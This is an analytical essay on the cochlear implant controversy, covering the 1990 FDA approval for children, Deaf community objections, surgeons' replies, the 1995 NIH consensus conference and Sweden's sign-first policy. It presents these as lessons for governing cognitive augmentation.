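# Lessons from the cochlear implant dispute for governing cognitive augmentation

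## Cochlear implants, Deaf communities and cognitive augmentation: the background

A cochlear implant is a surgically placed device that turns sound into electrical signals and sends them directly to the hearing nerve. US regulators approved it for adults in the mid-1980s and for children in 1990. Surgeons and most hearing parents welcomed the approval for children, but many Deaf organisations opposed it, and parts of the dispute continue. The capitalised "Deaf" refers to people who belong to a signing community and its culture. Lowercase "deaf" refers to anyone with the audiological condition, including people who lose their hearing at seventy and usually don't belong to that community.

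The dispute matters outside deafness because it left more than thirty years of evidence on how regulators, doctors, families and courts dealt with a device that connects to the nervous system and that some of the people it was meant for did not want. Governments may face something similar with cognitive augmentation, the use of technology to raise memory, attention, reasoning or communication above what the person, or people generally, would have without it. Which ways of handling cochlear implants reduced conflict, and would they work for brain implants and AI tools that strengthen healthy minds?

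### How the implant works

A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the ear, whereas a hearing aid only makes sound louder. Behind the ear, a microphone picks up sound and a speech processor selects and arranges it. A transmitter, held against the scalp by a magnet, sends the result by radio to a receiver that a surgeon has placed under the skin. The receiver turns the signal into electric pulses and sends them along an electrode array, a row of contacts threaded into the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. The contacts stimulate the hearing nerve, and with practice the brain comes to recognise the pulses as sound.

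Most of the difficulty is in deciding which pulses to send. *Cochlear Implants*, a technical report by a working group of the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the US professional body for speech therapists and audiologists, describes one scheme from 1995. The processor sorts incoming sound by frequency into 20 bands, finds the six to ten strongest peaks, and fires the matching electrodes one after another, 180 to 300 times a second. High-pitched sound goes to electrodes near the entrance of the cochlea and low-pitched sound to electrodes deeper in. An audiologist then sets a threshold and a maximum current for each of the patient's electrodes, and usually has to readjust them several times in the first year.

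A cochlear implant provides a rough substitute for hearing. NIDCD, the US government's research institute for deafness, describes it as a useful representation of sound and says that it does not restore normal hearing. Results vary enormously. The ASHA group reported in 2003 that the best users recognised 80% or more of words by sound alone, while others gained little beyond awareness of noises around them and some help with lip-reading. Devices have improved since, but results still vary widely. In *Predictors of Rehabilitation Outcomes Following Pediatric Cochlear Implantation*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that about 40% of implanted children have a malformed inner ear, a deficient hearing nerve or some other condition that makes the result especially hard to predict. Some of these children gain nothing, and clinicians have no agreed way of telling parents beforehand whether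 their child will benefit.

Age at surgery is one of the better predictors of how well an implant works. According to Wang and colleagues, the brain's hearing pathways are most adaptable until about age three and a half and much less so after seven. Without sound, other senses take over parts of the cortex that would have processed it. Adults who went deaf late can draw on memories of speech, but an early-deafened child, meaning one born deaf or deafened before learning a spoken language, has to learn speech from the start. Specialists now widely recommend implanting such children before 12 months. US approval at first covered children from the age of two, and since 2020 it has covered them from nine months.

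*Receptive Vocabulary Outcomes in Children with Cochlear Implants*, a study across several clinics, compared vocabulary scores by age at implantation. Among children with no additional difficulties, none of those implanted before 12 months scored below the expected range, compared with 8% of those implanted between 12 and 24 months and 52% of those implanted after 25 months. The groups were small (the 52% is twelve children), and children who get implants late were often diagnosed late too. Family circumstances probably explain some of the gap as well. Wang and colleagues cite research in which better-educated parents obtained earlier surgery and better language results for their children even where somebody else paid the bills. Still, many studies consistently find that earlier implantation is associated with better results. If implants work best in infancy, nobody can ask the child who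 will live with one, and this is the hardest feature of the dispute.

### Signing and the sensitive period

Sign languages are languages in their own right, not mime or English on the hands, as many people assume. Linguists came to accept this after 1960, when William Stokoe of Gallaudet College, a college for deaf students in Washington, documented American Sign Language (ASL) as a language. Signs have parts, as words do. In French Sign Language, for example, the signs for "cake" and "soap" share a handshape and a place on the cheek and differ only in movement, much as "pat" and "bat" differ in one sound (*Language experience in LSF development*). ASL has its own word order, which signers can change if they mark the change with a pause, a tilt of the head or a facial expression. There are probably several hundred sign languages, most of them unrelated to the spoken languages around them.

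ASHA's members include the therapists who teach implanted children to talk, so the association has no obvious motive to favor signing. Yet its 2019 official position, *American Sign Language (ASL)*, affirms that ASL is a full language distinct from English. It also includes two findings that matter for implants. Children who see ASL early reach the usual language milestones on the same timetable as children who hear speech, and the sensitive period, the first years of life in which children learn a first language most readily, applies to both signed and spoken languages.

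Language deprivation is the lasting harm a child suffers from having no fully accessible language during the sensitive period. In *Argument ordering in simple sentences*, Miles, Hatrak and colleagues (2024) studied eleven adults who had been deprived in this way. All were born deaf into hearing families that did not sign, and they first met ASL between the ages of 9 and 21. They and seventeen people who had signed from birth described simple line drawings of one person doing something, sometimes to another person. The lifelong signers agreed with one another and followed ASL word order, but the late learners did not, though they had been signing for almost twenty years on average. In a description of a boy hitting a girl, only word order shows who hit whom, so the loss affects a basic part of grammar. The sample is tiny, and nine of the eleven grew up abroad with little or no schooling, which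 could account for part of the difference. The late learners are also extreme cases, since most implanted children get at least some speech.

The prevalence and causes of milder deprivation are more open to argument. Murray, Hall and Snoddon (2019), in *Education and health of children with hearing loss*, argue that language deprivation contributes more than hearing loss itself to the poor schooling and health of many deaf people. They estimate that fewer than 6% of deaf children in the United States, and fewer than 2% worldwide, get access to a sign language in early childhood. All three advocate signing, two of them work in Deaf studies or early childhood education, and they themselves call the global data poor. *Language acquisition for deaf children* (2012) attributes the deprivation to professionals who advise families to keep an implanted child away from signing, not to the implant.

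Both sides cite the sensitive period, surgeons as a reason to deliver sound early and advocates of signing as a reason to offer a sign language at once, because nobody knows yet whether the sound will be good enough.

### A community that most members join from outside

Unlike most languages, sign languages usually don't pass from parent to child, because more than 90% of deaf children are born into hearing families (Nielson and Mayberry 2025, *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*). The familiar figure of "ten percent" with deaf parents is probably too high. In *Chasing the mythical ten percent*, Mitchell and Karchmer (2004) reexamined a national survey of US pupils in special education and found that under 5% were known to have even one deaf parent.

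New members therefore join the community at school. In *Signs of Resistance*, a history of Deaf Americans before the Second World War, Burch (2002) traces this to the first permanent residential school, which opened in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1817 and taught in sign. Pupils from scattered hearing households learned a common language there, and as adults they joined Deaf clubs and churches, read Deaf newspapers and married one another. One of Burch's examples is Thomas Fox, who lost his hearing to meningitis at ten. He could speak well but could not master lip-reading, and wrote that at the New York School for the Deaf "a marvelously new life opened itself". He stayed on as a teacher there for fifty years.

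This pattern largely explains why the later argument was so heated. If hearing parents do not send a deaf child to a signing school, the Deaf community loses a member it would otherwise have gained, even though Deaf families' own choices have not changed.

### Two views of deafness

People who hold the medical view regard deafness as an impairment to be treated. They point out that untreated hearing loss can hold back speech, thinking and social development, which harms the child, the family and society. They say an implant lets many children learn their parents' spoken language, attend ordinary classes, hear approaching cars and use a telephone. Because these benefits become less likely with each year of delay, they regard waiting as a decision too, and often a harmful one.

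People who hold the cultural view regard the Deaf as a linguistic and cultural minority whose main difficulties come from barriers in society. The psychologist Lane (2005), in *Etnicità, Etica e il Mondo dei Sordi*, a lecture given in Milan, described a "Deaf-World" of people whose first language is a sign language and who identify with that minority, distinct from the much larger population with hearing loss. Burch's history describes how employers refused to hire Deaf workers, insurers would not cover them, and a number of US states banned deaf people from driving. The telephone, radio and talking pictures benefited most citizens but often marginalized Deaf people further. On this view, a signing child with Deaf friends lacks nothing that surgery should supply, and the remedy is to change schools, workplaces and laws.

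Mitchell (2016), in *Demographics for Deaf Education*, separates a third, "social" perspective from the cultural one, and many people hold some mixture of views. The two camps barely disagree about adults who go deaf late. Gallaudet University's *History Through Deaf Eyes*, a short exhibition text, notes that deaf people generally regard the implant as a boon for this group. The dispute is about children. Part of it is factual, and better studies can narrow disagreement about how likely an implanted child is to acquire a full spoken language. The rest is about whether a Deaf life is a good outcome for a child or a second-best one, which outcome studies won't settle.

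### Milan, 1880

Deaf organisations came to the cochlear implant dispute remembering oralism, the doctrine that deaf people should be taught through speech rather than signs. In September 1880 an international congress of teachers of the deaf met in Milan. More than half of its 164 delegates were Italian, and at most a handful were deaf. They voted 160 to 4 that teachers should prefer speech to signs, and then 150 to 16 for the "pure oral method", on the ground that using signs alongside speech damaged articulation, lip-reading and "the precision of ideas". Deaf History - Europe's *Milan 1880* reprints the texts. The National Deaf Life Museum's *Oral Education as Emancipation* explains that oralists sincerely believed that signing cut deaf people off from everybody else and invited discrimination, and that speech would free them, but many Deaf leaders thought the oralists were the oppressors.

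The congress had no power over any school, and its influence is easily overstated. American reformers had begun pressing for speech-only teaching after the Civil War. By the First World War, more than 80% of deaf children in the United States were taught by the oral method, at least officially, but Burch found that pupils still signed in school and that hearing teachers relied on signing too. Two abstracts in Leiden University's *Abstracts through the hands of signers* contrast France, where schools applied the resolutions strictly and widely, with the Netherlands, where practice differed between institutions.

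Milan has hardly faded as a symbol, though. In 2010 the same series of congresses, meeting in Vancouver, formally rejected the 1880 resolutions. The president of the National Association of the Deaf, the main US Deaf organisation, said this fulfilled "a dream that we have had for 130 years", as Gallaudet University reported in *President Welcomes Back Student Body*. In July 2025 the World Federation of the Deaf and its European and Italian counterparts renounced the resolutions again, "fully and unequivocally", in the *Declaration of the 24th International Congress on the Education of the Deaf*, blaming them for the language deprivation of generations of deaf children. The federation's president told that congress, in remarks published with the World Federation of the Deaf's *Joint Declaration*, that some people in the room still held to the ethos of Milan.

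Deaf organisations had reason to see a parallel between cochlear implants and what happened in 1880. That year, hearing experts promised that a new method would bring deaf children into the hearing world. The children had to give up signing, and almost no deaf people had a vote. A century later, clinicians told the parents of implanted children not to sign.

### Restoration, augmentation and the signs of conflict

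Restoration is the use of technology to give or return an ability that most people have. Cochlear implants count as restoration, including for children born deaf. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a system that records from or stimulates the brain and links it to a computer. Cochlear implants are closely related to BCIs but fall just outside this definition because they stimulate a nerve. A BCI can be used for restoration, such as letting a paralysed person type, or for cognitive augmentation, such as helping a healthy office worker remember more. AI tools can augment people without surgery.

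The line between treatment and enhancement can shift because it depends on what most people can do. If most people come to rely on an augmentation, the abilities it provides become normal, and people who decline it start to look impaired. Deaf Americans experienced something similar when telephones became common.

Five signs of conflict can help show whether a policy reduced it, and they are available for most episodes of the implant dispute: protests, official positions, lawsuits, refusals to cooperate, and hostility reported by families. Nobody appears to have measured the conflict directly by putting the same questions to the same groups before and after a decision, so any claim that a policy reduced it rests on these indirect signs and on timing. Protests can stop because the protesters were satisfied or because they lost and gave up. Official positions reflect the views of leaders, and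 Burch warns that even the best community records rely heavily on leaders and outspoken people. The subject of a dispute can also change without the dispute shrinking. According to Gallaudet's exhibition text, as implants for children became more common, the debate shifted from the device itself to the schooling and visual language an implanted child should receive.

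## The 1990 approval of implants for children and the Deaf objection

On 27 June 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, allowed Cochlear Corporation to sell its Nucleus 22-channel implant for children aged two to seventeen. The company had applied about thirteen months earlier, on 15 May 1989, according to beudamed's *Implant, Cochlear*, a copy of the FDA's entry for the device. The implant was in Class III, the FDA's most tightly controlled category, so the company first had to show that it was safe and effective. The agency's ear, nose and throat panel recommended approval.

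The company's evidence covered 200 children, all profoundly deaf in both ears, from trials that began in 1985 for ten- to seventeen-year-olds and in November 1986 for younger children. These details come from *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991), the position paper in which the National Association of the Deaf attacked the decision. The FDA approved the device for children born deaf, but its panel required a warning on the packaging that they might get no benefit.

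### What the trials measured

Most early tests measured how well children heard speech. In a closed-set test, the child hears a word and picks the matching picture from a few. In an open-set test, the child must repeat the word without being given choices, which is harder and much closer to conversation. Staller and Beiter, who worked for the manufacturer, and their colleagues reported in *Pediatric performance with the nucleus 22-channel cochlear implant system* (1991) significant benefit across a broad range of abilities among 80 children after a year's use.

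Geers and Moog (1992) gathered the wider results in *The Central Institute for the Deaf Cochlear Implant Study*. Among 142 children who had used the implant for a year, 54% had improved significantly on closed-set tests and 43% could understand a few words in an open set. After three years the figures were 71% and 67%, though only twelve children had used it that long. The implant also helped with lip-reading. After a year, 43 children averaged 51% on test sentences by lip-reading alone and 71% when they could also listen.

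Children with implants did better than children with tactile aids, which turn sound into vibrations on the skin, and better than hearing-aid users with the deepest hearing losses. They did no better than hearing-aid users with slightly more hearing, and worse than those with a little more still. The gains were also hard to attribute to the implant, because many children in the trials started getting far more speech and listening practice at about the time of surgery. Geers and Moog thought this training might explain none, some or all of the gains. In one study that gave implant and tactile-aid users equal extra practice, the results favoured the implant, but every group improved faster while the practice lasted.

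Researchers had hardly looked at language itself. One team measured the average length of children's utterances before and after a year with the implant and found no significant change. Geers and Moog were running a better-controlled study at their own school in St Louis, which taught through speech. They matched each implanted child with one tactile-aid user and one hearing-aid user and gave all three the same schooling. In the first six sets, the implanted children gained most in hearing and producing speech. In spoken language, implant and tactile-aid users both gained more than hearing-aid users, though the differences were less clear. The sample was very small, and four of the six implanted children had lost their hearing to meningitis rather than being born deaf. Geers and Moog wrote that even after two or three years, most implanted children still relied mainly on lip-reading or signs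 to understand people.

### The charges and the demands

A six-member task force chaired by the psychologist Harlan Lane wrote the association's position paper in December 1990, and the board adopted it on 2 February 1991. The paper called the FDA's decision "unsound scientifically, procedurally, and ethically".

The National Association of the Deaf argued on scientific grounds that implanting early-deafened children was still highly experimental. It saw no evidence that these children heard speech materially better, or learned English better, than they would with hearing aids or with no aid at all. It also inferred that giving a profoundly deaf child a little more hearing probably wouldn't help much at school, because severely deaf pupils did barely better there than profoundly deaf ones. Nobody had studied whether the surgery and the years of speech training would delay a child's learning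 to sign, or how implanted children would fare as deaf adults.

Judged against the data of the time, the association's position on speech perception was too strong as a general claim, since many implanted children had clearly improved. But the association was writing about early-deafened children, and the published averages mixed them with children who had lost their hearing later. It also set a higher standard. It wanted researchers to test whether a child could follow ordinary conversation in a moderately noisy room, which is much harder than recognising a few isolated words. Geers and Moog's review largely supports the association on English, and on hearing aids for children with some remaining hearing.

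The association's procedural objection was that the FDA had formally consulted ear specialists, speech and hearing scientists, manufacturers, parents and its own staff, but no Deaf organisations and no scholars of sign language or Deaf education. It thought the omitted groups had relevant knowledge as well as an interest in the outcome, because most early-deafened children with implants would later sign at school and many would join the Deaf community.

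The association's ethical objections started from the fact that deafness isn't fatal. It described the operation as invasive surgery for "putative life enhancement", so it classed as enhancement a device that doctors regarded as restoring a missing sense. It added that deaf adults overwhelmingly declined implants when offered them, and that the parents who decided for children often knew little about Deaf people. Its last and most far-reaching objection, based on the cultural view, was that society should not alter a child biologically to move them from a minority into the majority, even if that would make the child's life easier.

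The association wanted the FDA to withdraw its approval and change how it evaluated implants for children. It asked the government's deafness research institute to study the children who already had implants, including their mental health and social adjustment, and meanwhile to fund further implants in early-deafened children only in small, tightly controlled studies. It wanted Deaf leaders to take part in all funded research on deaf children, and ethicists, doctors and Deaf scholars to meet to discuss the ethics. It also called on hospitals to refuse to implant early-deafened children and to give parents a copy of the position paper.

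### Facts and values

Research could answer many of the questions in this dispute. Researchers can measure whether implanted children understand speech, learn English, start signing late or grow up unhappy, although some of the answers take twenty years. They can also ask parents what they knew when they signed the consent form. Whether the FDA consulted Deaf organisations is also a question of fact.

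The claim about adults also looks factual, but even if true, it would be weak evidence of what someone implanted at two would have wanted. People born deaf who get an implant as adults usually gain little understanding of speech from it, so a deaf adult could refuse one simply because it would not help much.

The minority argument, by contrast, is meant to hold even if the implant works. D'Antonio (1993), in the *Los Angeles Times* report *Sound & Fury*, quotes Lane's book *The Mask of Benevolence*, which compares the implant to an operation that would turn black children white: "Even if we could," Lane wrote, "we should not." Later, in *Ethical issues in cochlear implant surgery*, Lane and Grodin (1997) set the factual dispute aside and asked whether the surgery would be ethical if it gave most children close to normal hearing. They drew a parallel with transracial adoption, where parents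 also raise a child who may belong to a culture they don't share.

The argument needs two premises: that a deaf baby in a hearing family already has some claim to Deaf culture, or the culture has some claim to the baby, and that the harms of deafness come mostly from how other people behave, as the harms of being black in a racist country do. Davis (1997), in *Cochlear Implants and the Claims of Culture*, rejected the first premise, arguing that a physical characteristic does not make anyone a member of a culture, so hearing parents who choose an implant do nothing wrong even if deafness is a culture rather than a disability. The second premise is also shaky. A black child can understand its parents' speech from birth, whereas a deaf child of hearing parents cannot, however kind everybody is. Lane's side would answer that the parents can learn to sign, which is true, but they must do it early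 and it takes a good deal of effort.

Lane did not oppose the device itself. D'Antonio reports that Lane was the psychological consultant to a Boston implant team that treated only adults, and that he had never had a serious conflict with colleagues there over a patient.

### The surgeons' reply

Thomas Balkany, an ear surgeon at the University of Miami, argued for implants in *A brief perspective on cochlear implants*, a 1993 editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He called Deaf culture "rich and fulfilling" but wrote that a deaf five-year-old knows about 200 words, spoken or signed, while a hearing one knows at least 5,000. The average sixteen-year-old who relies on sign, he wrote, reads at the level of an eight- or nine-year-old. He noted that federal law already required doctors to identify and treat even mild hearing loss from birth, and concluded that discouraging implants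 was against the interests of many children and their families.

*Misrepresentation of Deaf Community's anti-CI views* (Pollard, 1993) responded to the editorial point by point within a week. Pollard, a psychologist at the University of Rochester Medical Center, objected that sign and English build words so differently that comparing vocabulary counts between them is meaningless. Pollard also argued that sign language could not explain the poor reading, because schools did not teach most deaf children in ASL. Pollard seems right about the reading scores, at least. If most of these teenagers were not taught in ASL, their scores are just as good an argument for teaching them in it. But the figures were also a reminder that many deaf children were doing badly, and that "wait and see" had drawbacks.

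Balkany, Hodges and Goodman (1996) gave the full ethical reply in *Ethics of cochlear implantation in young children*. They accused certain Deaf leaders of setting the needs of Deaf society against the rights of deaf children and their families, and of causing "misunderstanding, anger, and violence" by calling surgeons unethical and implants child abuse. They also found the leaders' position contradictory, because the leaders denied that deafness was a disability but supported disability benefits for the deaf, and said both that implants did not work and that they worked so well that they would eliminate deafness. They argued that medical ethics puts the child's best interests ahead of those of any special interest group and leaves parents to judge what those interests are.

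Neither contradiction is as serious as it looks. Someone who thinks society puts barriers in the way of Deaf people can consistently want compensation for those barriers. Someone can also consistently believe that implants don't work yet and that they would threaten Deaf culture if they did. *Ethics of cochlear implantation in young children* (Lane and Bahan, 1998), a reply in the same journal, made the two claims separately. It argued that the surgery was experimental because it had not been shown to give children language, and that if surgeons ever had a perfect implant, they could not both offer it to every deaf child and keep their promise to protect Deaf culture.

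The point about parents is much harder to answer. Somebody has to decide for a two-year-old, and a national organisation neither knows the child nor has to raise them. "These are not their children," the surgeon Noel Cohen told D'Antonio. The mother of a seventeen-year-old in Arkansas had spent years on daily speech therapy and practice at home so that her daughter could live in the wider world and belong to her own family. She did not want strangers telling her she had chosen badly. But the argument only works for parents who know what they are choosing between. The association had a fair complaint here, because most hearing parents had never met a Deaf adult and heard about deafness from the people offering the operation.

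Much of the public debate relied on anecdotes. The television programme *60 Minutes* showed Caitlin Parton, an eight-year-old with an implant, chatting and passing hearing tests, and parents flooded deaf organisations with enquiries. Unlike a child born deaf, Parton had heard speech until she lost her hearing at 22 months. On the other side, an eighteen-year-old student at Gallaudet University told D'Antonio that she had had her implant removed because she could not tell a barking dog from a telephone.

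Jeffrey Cohen, who led an organisation of 20,000 families with deaf children, took a middle position. He thought that a small number of children benefited a lot and that their parents should have the option, but that most implanted children would still need sign language and contact with Deaf adults. He and his wife had decided against an implant for their own daughter.

### Who counted as an expert

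The omission of Deaf organisations in 1990 was more than a simple oversight, because it followed fairly naturally from how the FDA had posed the question. If the problem is that a child can't hear, the useful experts are ear surgeons, audiologists and engineers, and success is a better score on a hearing test. Deaf adults who are content without hearing then have nothing obvious to contribute. Campbell (2005), in *Selling the Cochlear Implant*, argues that the implant won acceptance largely because doctors and manufacturers, once deafness could be treated, could take for granted that it needed treating, and recruited teachers, therapists and governments on that basis. Campbell is openly hostile to the implant industry and says little about the families who wanted the device, but the list of groups the FDA consulted fits the argument well.

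The framing also affected which children entered the trials. According to *Global regulatory review needed for cochlear implants*, by Humphries, Kushalnagar and colleagues, the children picked for the trials had been deaf only a short while and had families and schools committed to speech, since such children were the most likely to succeed. Humphries and colleagues infer that few or none of the children were born deaf. This is a guess, because they could find no figures on when the children lost their hearing, and other researchers had already compared 26 implant users who had all lost their hearing before the age of three. Still, if the selection was as Humphries and colleagues describe, the results are weaker evidence about the children the Deaf organisations were most worried about.

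Humphries and colleagues compare the implant with hip replacements, which the FDA expects to restore mobility and relieve pain. They could not find any statement of what "effective" meant for the implant. The device was clearly effective at detecting sound, but the trials had not tested whether it could give a small child a first language.

A device regulator checks safety and effectiveness, so it seems reasonable to say that the FDA had no mandate to weigh the future of a minority culture. But that doesn't excuse leaving out language, which is an ordinary clinical outcome and the main reason hearing parents wanted the implant. People who taught deaf children in sign, or studied how they learn it, would presumably have asked about language straight away. The FDA may well have approved the device anyway, perhaps with a requirement for longer studies. It is harder to guess how consulting Deaf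 organisations would have affected the conflict, because the association objected to the surgery itself and not only to the way the FDA had handled it.

The conflict grew in the years after the approval. An official of the Alexander Graham Bell Association, which promotes speech for deaf children, told D'Antonio that the old quarrel between speech and sign had quieted down "until the implants and deaf pride came along". Deaf pride predated the approval. A student protest had won Gallaudet University its first deaf president in 1988, so the FDA's decision gave an existing movement a target. The opposition did not stop the operations. For around 1993, *Speech perception after multichannel cochlear implantation in the pediatric patient* (Shea, Domico and Lupfer, 1994) reports 870 implanted children in the United States, while the Associated Press' *Some Deaf Advocates Denounce Ear Implants That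 Reproduce Sound* (1993) reports 2,500, which may include other countries.

### The 1995 consensus conference

In May 1995 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, held a consensus conference on cochlear implants, at which experts presented evidence in public and an independent panel then wrote an agreed statement. The paediatrician and ethicist Lantos points out in *Ethics for the Pediatrician* that the conference had a much narrower scope than the meeting the National Association of the Deaf had asked for, and that nobody on the panel represented Deaf culture.

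The fourteen panel members were mostly ear surgeons, audiologists and speech scientists, though they included a specialist in paediatric ethics. Of the 24 invited speakers, three worked for implant manufacturers, and none gave a talk on sign language or Deaf culture. The resulting statement, the NIH's *Cochlear Implants in Adults and Children* (1995), explains that the panel left sign language aside because the conference was about new information on the technology. The panel acknowledged the value of bilingual approaches, but its findings were meant only for families "whose philosophy of communication is dedicated to spoken discourse", who had already settled one of the main questions in dispute.

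The evidence for early-deafened children was more favorable than in 1991. The panel found that they benefited from implants and that the benefits grew with continued use. Children who had learned to talk before going deaf still did better, but the gap seemed to narrow with time. Children born deaf did about as well in hearing tests as those deafened early by meningitis, if both groups got implants before age six. A year after surgery, implanted children's speech was twice as intelligible as is typical for profoundly deaf children. The operation was fairly safe, with major complications in about 5% of adults and a smaller percentage of children, and no deaths.

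Much of the association's list was still open, however. The NIH panel could not explain or predict why results varied so much from child to child. Only small studies had looked at language, and they suggested some gains in spoken language. There were no data on thinking or schoolwork, and research on psychological effects lagged behind in children compared with adults. The panel's statement is not quite consistent on how implanted children should communicate. The panel credited speech-based training with substantially clearer speech than programmes built on signing, but a little later described the effects of communication method as insufficiently documented. An earlier study, *Independent evaluation of the speech perception abilities of children* (1991), had found that communication method helped predict scores on one open-set test but made little difference across the full set of tests.

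Some of the panel's recommendations were close to what the association had wanted. It called for long-term studies comparing implanted children with hearing children, hearing-aid users and children who used ASL, and for better measures of quality of life. Doctors had to tell parents that results were unpredictable and that there were alternatives such as sign language. But the panel left the decision with parents, did not suggest putting them in touch with Deaf people, and did not endorse any halt to surgery. It did advise against lowering the minimum age of two until more data came in.

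The manufacturer kept collecting data. Staller and Beiter's *Long-term performance of prelinguistically deaf children* followed 178 children for five years and found that those who became deaf before they had language kept improving on speech tests throughout. Like the earlier data, these results came from the company and concerned the hearing of speech, but they do count against the 1991 claim that such children got no material benefit. Larger studies of language came later.

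None of this calmed the dispute in the short run. Balkany, Lane and their co-authors published their sharpest exchanges after the conference, between 1996 and 1998. Lantos cites a 1997 newspaper report of a radical minority who picketed speech-only schools and stopped parents of implanted children in shopping malls to ask why they butchered deaf babies. Henkel (2013) records in *History of the Cochlear Implant* that the FDA meanwhile lowered the minimum age to 18 months in 1998 and to 12 months in 2000. Also in 2000, the National Association of the Deaf replaced its 1991 paper with a very different one.

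## Sweden and the Netherlands: two attempts at agreement

In 2000, Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare recommended that hospital teams consider a deaf child for implant surgery only if the family had accepted the role of sign language and had started signing with the child. Clinicians in many other countries were telling parents not to sign. The Netherlands did not make signing a condition of surgery. Its implant teams, parents and Deaf organisations tried to reach agreement through discussion, and its government took most of the 1990s to decide whether to pay for the operation.

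### What Sweden asked of families

Sweden's policy on implants grew out of its policy on schools. *Changes in Educational Planning for Deaf and Hard of Hearing Children* (Dammeyer and Ohna, 2021) traces the school policy through three decades of government papers. Swedish schools had long taught deaf children through speech, despite steady objections from the Swedish Association for the Deaf. In the 1970s the government promised immigrants equality and a free choice of culture, including teaching in both their first language and Swedish, and then applied the same reasoning to deaf children. The schools for the deaf became officially bilingual in 1981, and Sweden became the first country to recognise a sign language as a language in its own right. From 1983 the curriculum required teachers to teach in Swedish Sign Language, while pupils learned Swedish as a separate subject, mostly in writing.

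When surgeons gave the first Swedish child an implant in 1991, the country already had signing schools and expected hearing parents of deaf children to learn to sign. Some foreigners thought Sweden forced these parents to learn. In *Deaf educational policies in Sweden*, the linguist Svartholm (1995) replied that nobody forced them, and that information about sign language and about what it is like to be deaf made them eager to learn. Svartholm conceded that in one sense they had no choice, because the national school system set every deaf child the goal of becoming bilingual.

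Sweden's condition for implants began as a shared understanding. In *Cochlear Implants in Deaf Children*, a report for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation concerned with human rights, the psychologist Preisler (2001) described an "official consensus" that a family must have established communication in sign language before a child could be a candidate. She knew of no other country with this requirement. Tvingstedt and Preisler, in *A Psychosocial Follow up Study of Children with Cochlear Implants*, cite the board's recommendation of 2000 as its written form. The recommendation depended on the two hospital teams that applied it, and they seem to have applied it loosely. The Gezondheidsraad, the Dutch government's health advisory council, reported in *Cochleaire implantatie bij kinderen* (2001) that all the children in Preisler's research could sign when they got their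 implants. But by Preisler's own account, some of the children signed well when she first saw them and others less well, and a few families communicated with gestures and single words or signs.

As far as these descriptions show, the condition did not include contact with Deaf adults. Families could meet Deaf people through sign classes and signing preschools, but nobody had to introduce them before surgery. Parents told the researchers that a good decision required full information, enough time to accept that their child was deaf, and meetings both with families whose child had an implant and with families who had decided against one. They also thought the child should be old enough to understand something of what was about to happen.

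The condition was meant to give every child a language, whether or not the implant worked. Parents could still accept or refuse the implant, but those who wanted it were supposed to learn a new language first. American surgeons who argued that parents should judge their own child's interests would presumably have objected to this requirement.

Sweden's national Deaf association was among those that spoke out against implants for young children in the 1990s, according to the Gezondheidsraad, which also lists Canada, Denmark, Germany, Norway and the United States. Some of these associations held protest marches. How Swedish Deaf organisations felt about the signing condition is poorly documented, since Preisler interviewed parents, teachers and implant teams rather than Deaf leaders.

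The teams also consulted poorly. In a survey by the European Union of the Deaf, none of the 50 implant teams that replied, from ten countries including Sweden, reported a deaf member. Preisler found that only two of the 22 people she interviewed on the Swedish teams signed well and had experience with deaf children. Almost half of the preschool teachers were negative or sceptical about what the teams had told them. Many had taught deaf children for over twenty years and had tried speech-only teaching and given it up. They now had to take instruction about deaf children from people who knew much less. Deaf people had influenced Swedish implant policy mainly through the schools, a decade before the first operation on a child.

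### Twenty-two children who signed first

The National Board of Health and Welfare supported a study of the early Swedish cases because most foreign research concerned children raised in spoken language, and was of little use in a country where families signed. Preisler and her colleagues began in 1995 and recruited 22 of the 27 children born between 1990 and 1994 who had received implants by the summer of 1996. All 22 had hearing parents and were between just under two and just under five years old at surgery. The researchers filmed them at home and at preschool every three months, making 129 recordings, and interviewed the parents, 28 teachers and the implant teams.

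These researchers wanted to know how the children talked, signed and played with the people around them, and what seemed to help, whereas the American trials had tested hearing.

All the children soon noticed sounds such as doorbells, aeroplanes and other children shouting, and all used their voices more. After two and a half to three and a half years with the implant, children could use several single words, and some could produce sentences of three to five words or longer. Many parents said daily life had become easier. Most were also convinced that their child needed sign language.

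Eight children did clearly better than the rest. They could converse in sign with parents, teachers and friends, and their group included the children who spoke and understood the most speech. Their parents were happy with the decision to operate, had communicated well with them before surgery, and did not press them to perform. Wearing the implant never caused conflict.

Ten children had less favourable conditions. Over time the adults around them switched to speech and became more directive, even though the children often missed what they said. Some of these children resisted demands to talk and some did not wear the implant regularly, which led to quarrels at home. The last four had rich signing at preschool but little or no useful speech, and the researchers and teachers considered them as deaf as they had been before the operation.

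The study is too weak to show that signing first makes an implant work better. It had no comparison group. Three of the eight most successful children had learned to talk before going deaf, and the eight had used their implants for seven months longer on average than the ten who struggled. It is also unclear whether relaxed and satisfied parents helped their children do well or felt that way because their children were doing well. The four children with hardly any speech had plenty of signing, at least at preschool. Still, the best speakers were signers, which counts against the fear that signing prevents speech.

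The study's finding about parents' motives matters more for the dispute. In research from places that favoured speech, parents often chose an implant because they were frustrated at being unable to communicate with their child. Tvingstedt and Preisler report that none of the Swedish parents gave this reason, and that these parents wanted to keep as many possibilities open as they could. A family that can already communicate with its child chooses an implant under much less pressure, and this may be the best argument for the Swedish order of events, whatever its effect on speech.

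### What happened at school

Twenty of the children took part in a follow-up after they started school, and the researchers filmed eighteen of them in lessons and breaks. By the end, the children had used their implants for five to seven and a half years. Ten attended ordinary classes with an assistant who signed, and ten attended signing classes at schools for the deaf. The split partly reflected the age at which they had gone deaf. Nine of the fifteen who had gone deaf before age two were in signing classes, compared with one of the five who had gone deaf later.

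At home, speech had largely replaced signing. Most children who used their implants could manage everyday spoken conversation. But the children's vocabulary was limited, and every parent, whichever school they had chosen, said they needed signs to explain anything complicated or abstract.

In ordinary classes the children coped well with one adult at a time but struggled in a room full of people. They seldom spoke up, and they often sat where they could see the teacher but not their classmates. Assistants rarely passed on small talk or the teacher's asides, and some did not sign very well. As the lessons became more abstract, some children spent more and more time alone with the assistant. The parents were satisfied for the moment, though several had already contacted a special school in case their child needed one.

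The children in the signing classes learned in groups of six to twelve, followed the lessons without difficulty, and did well academically. But they had few or no friends in their neighbourhoods, and their parents wanted them to hear more spoken Swedish. Three had stopped using their implants, one because of a fault in the device. The official goal was bilingualism in sign and spoken Swedish, but parents on both sides felt they had to give up one of the two.

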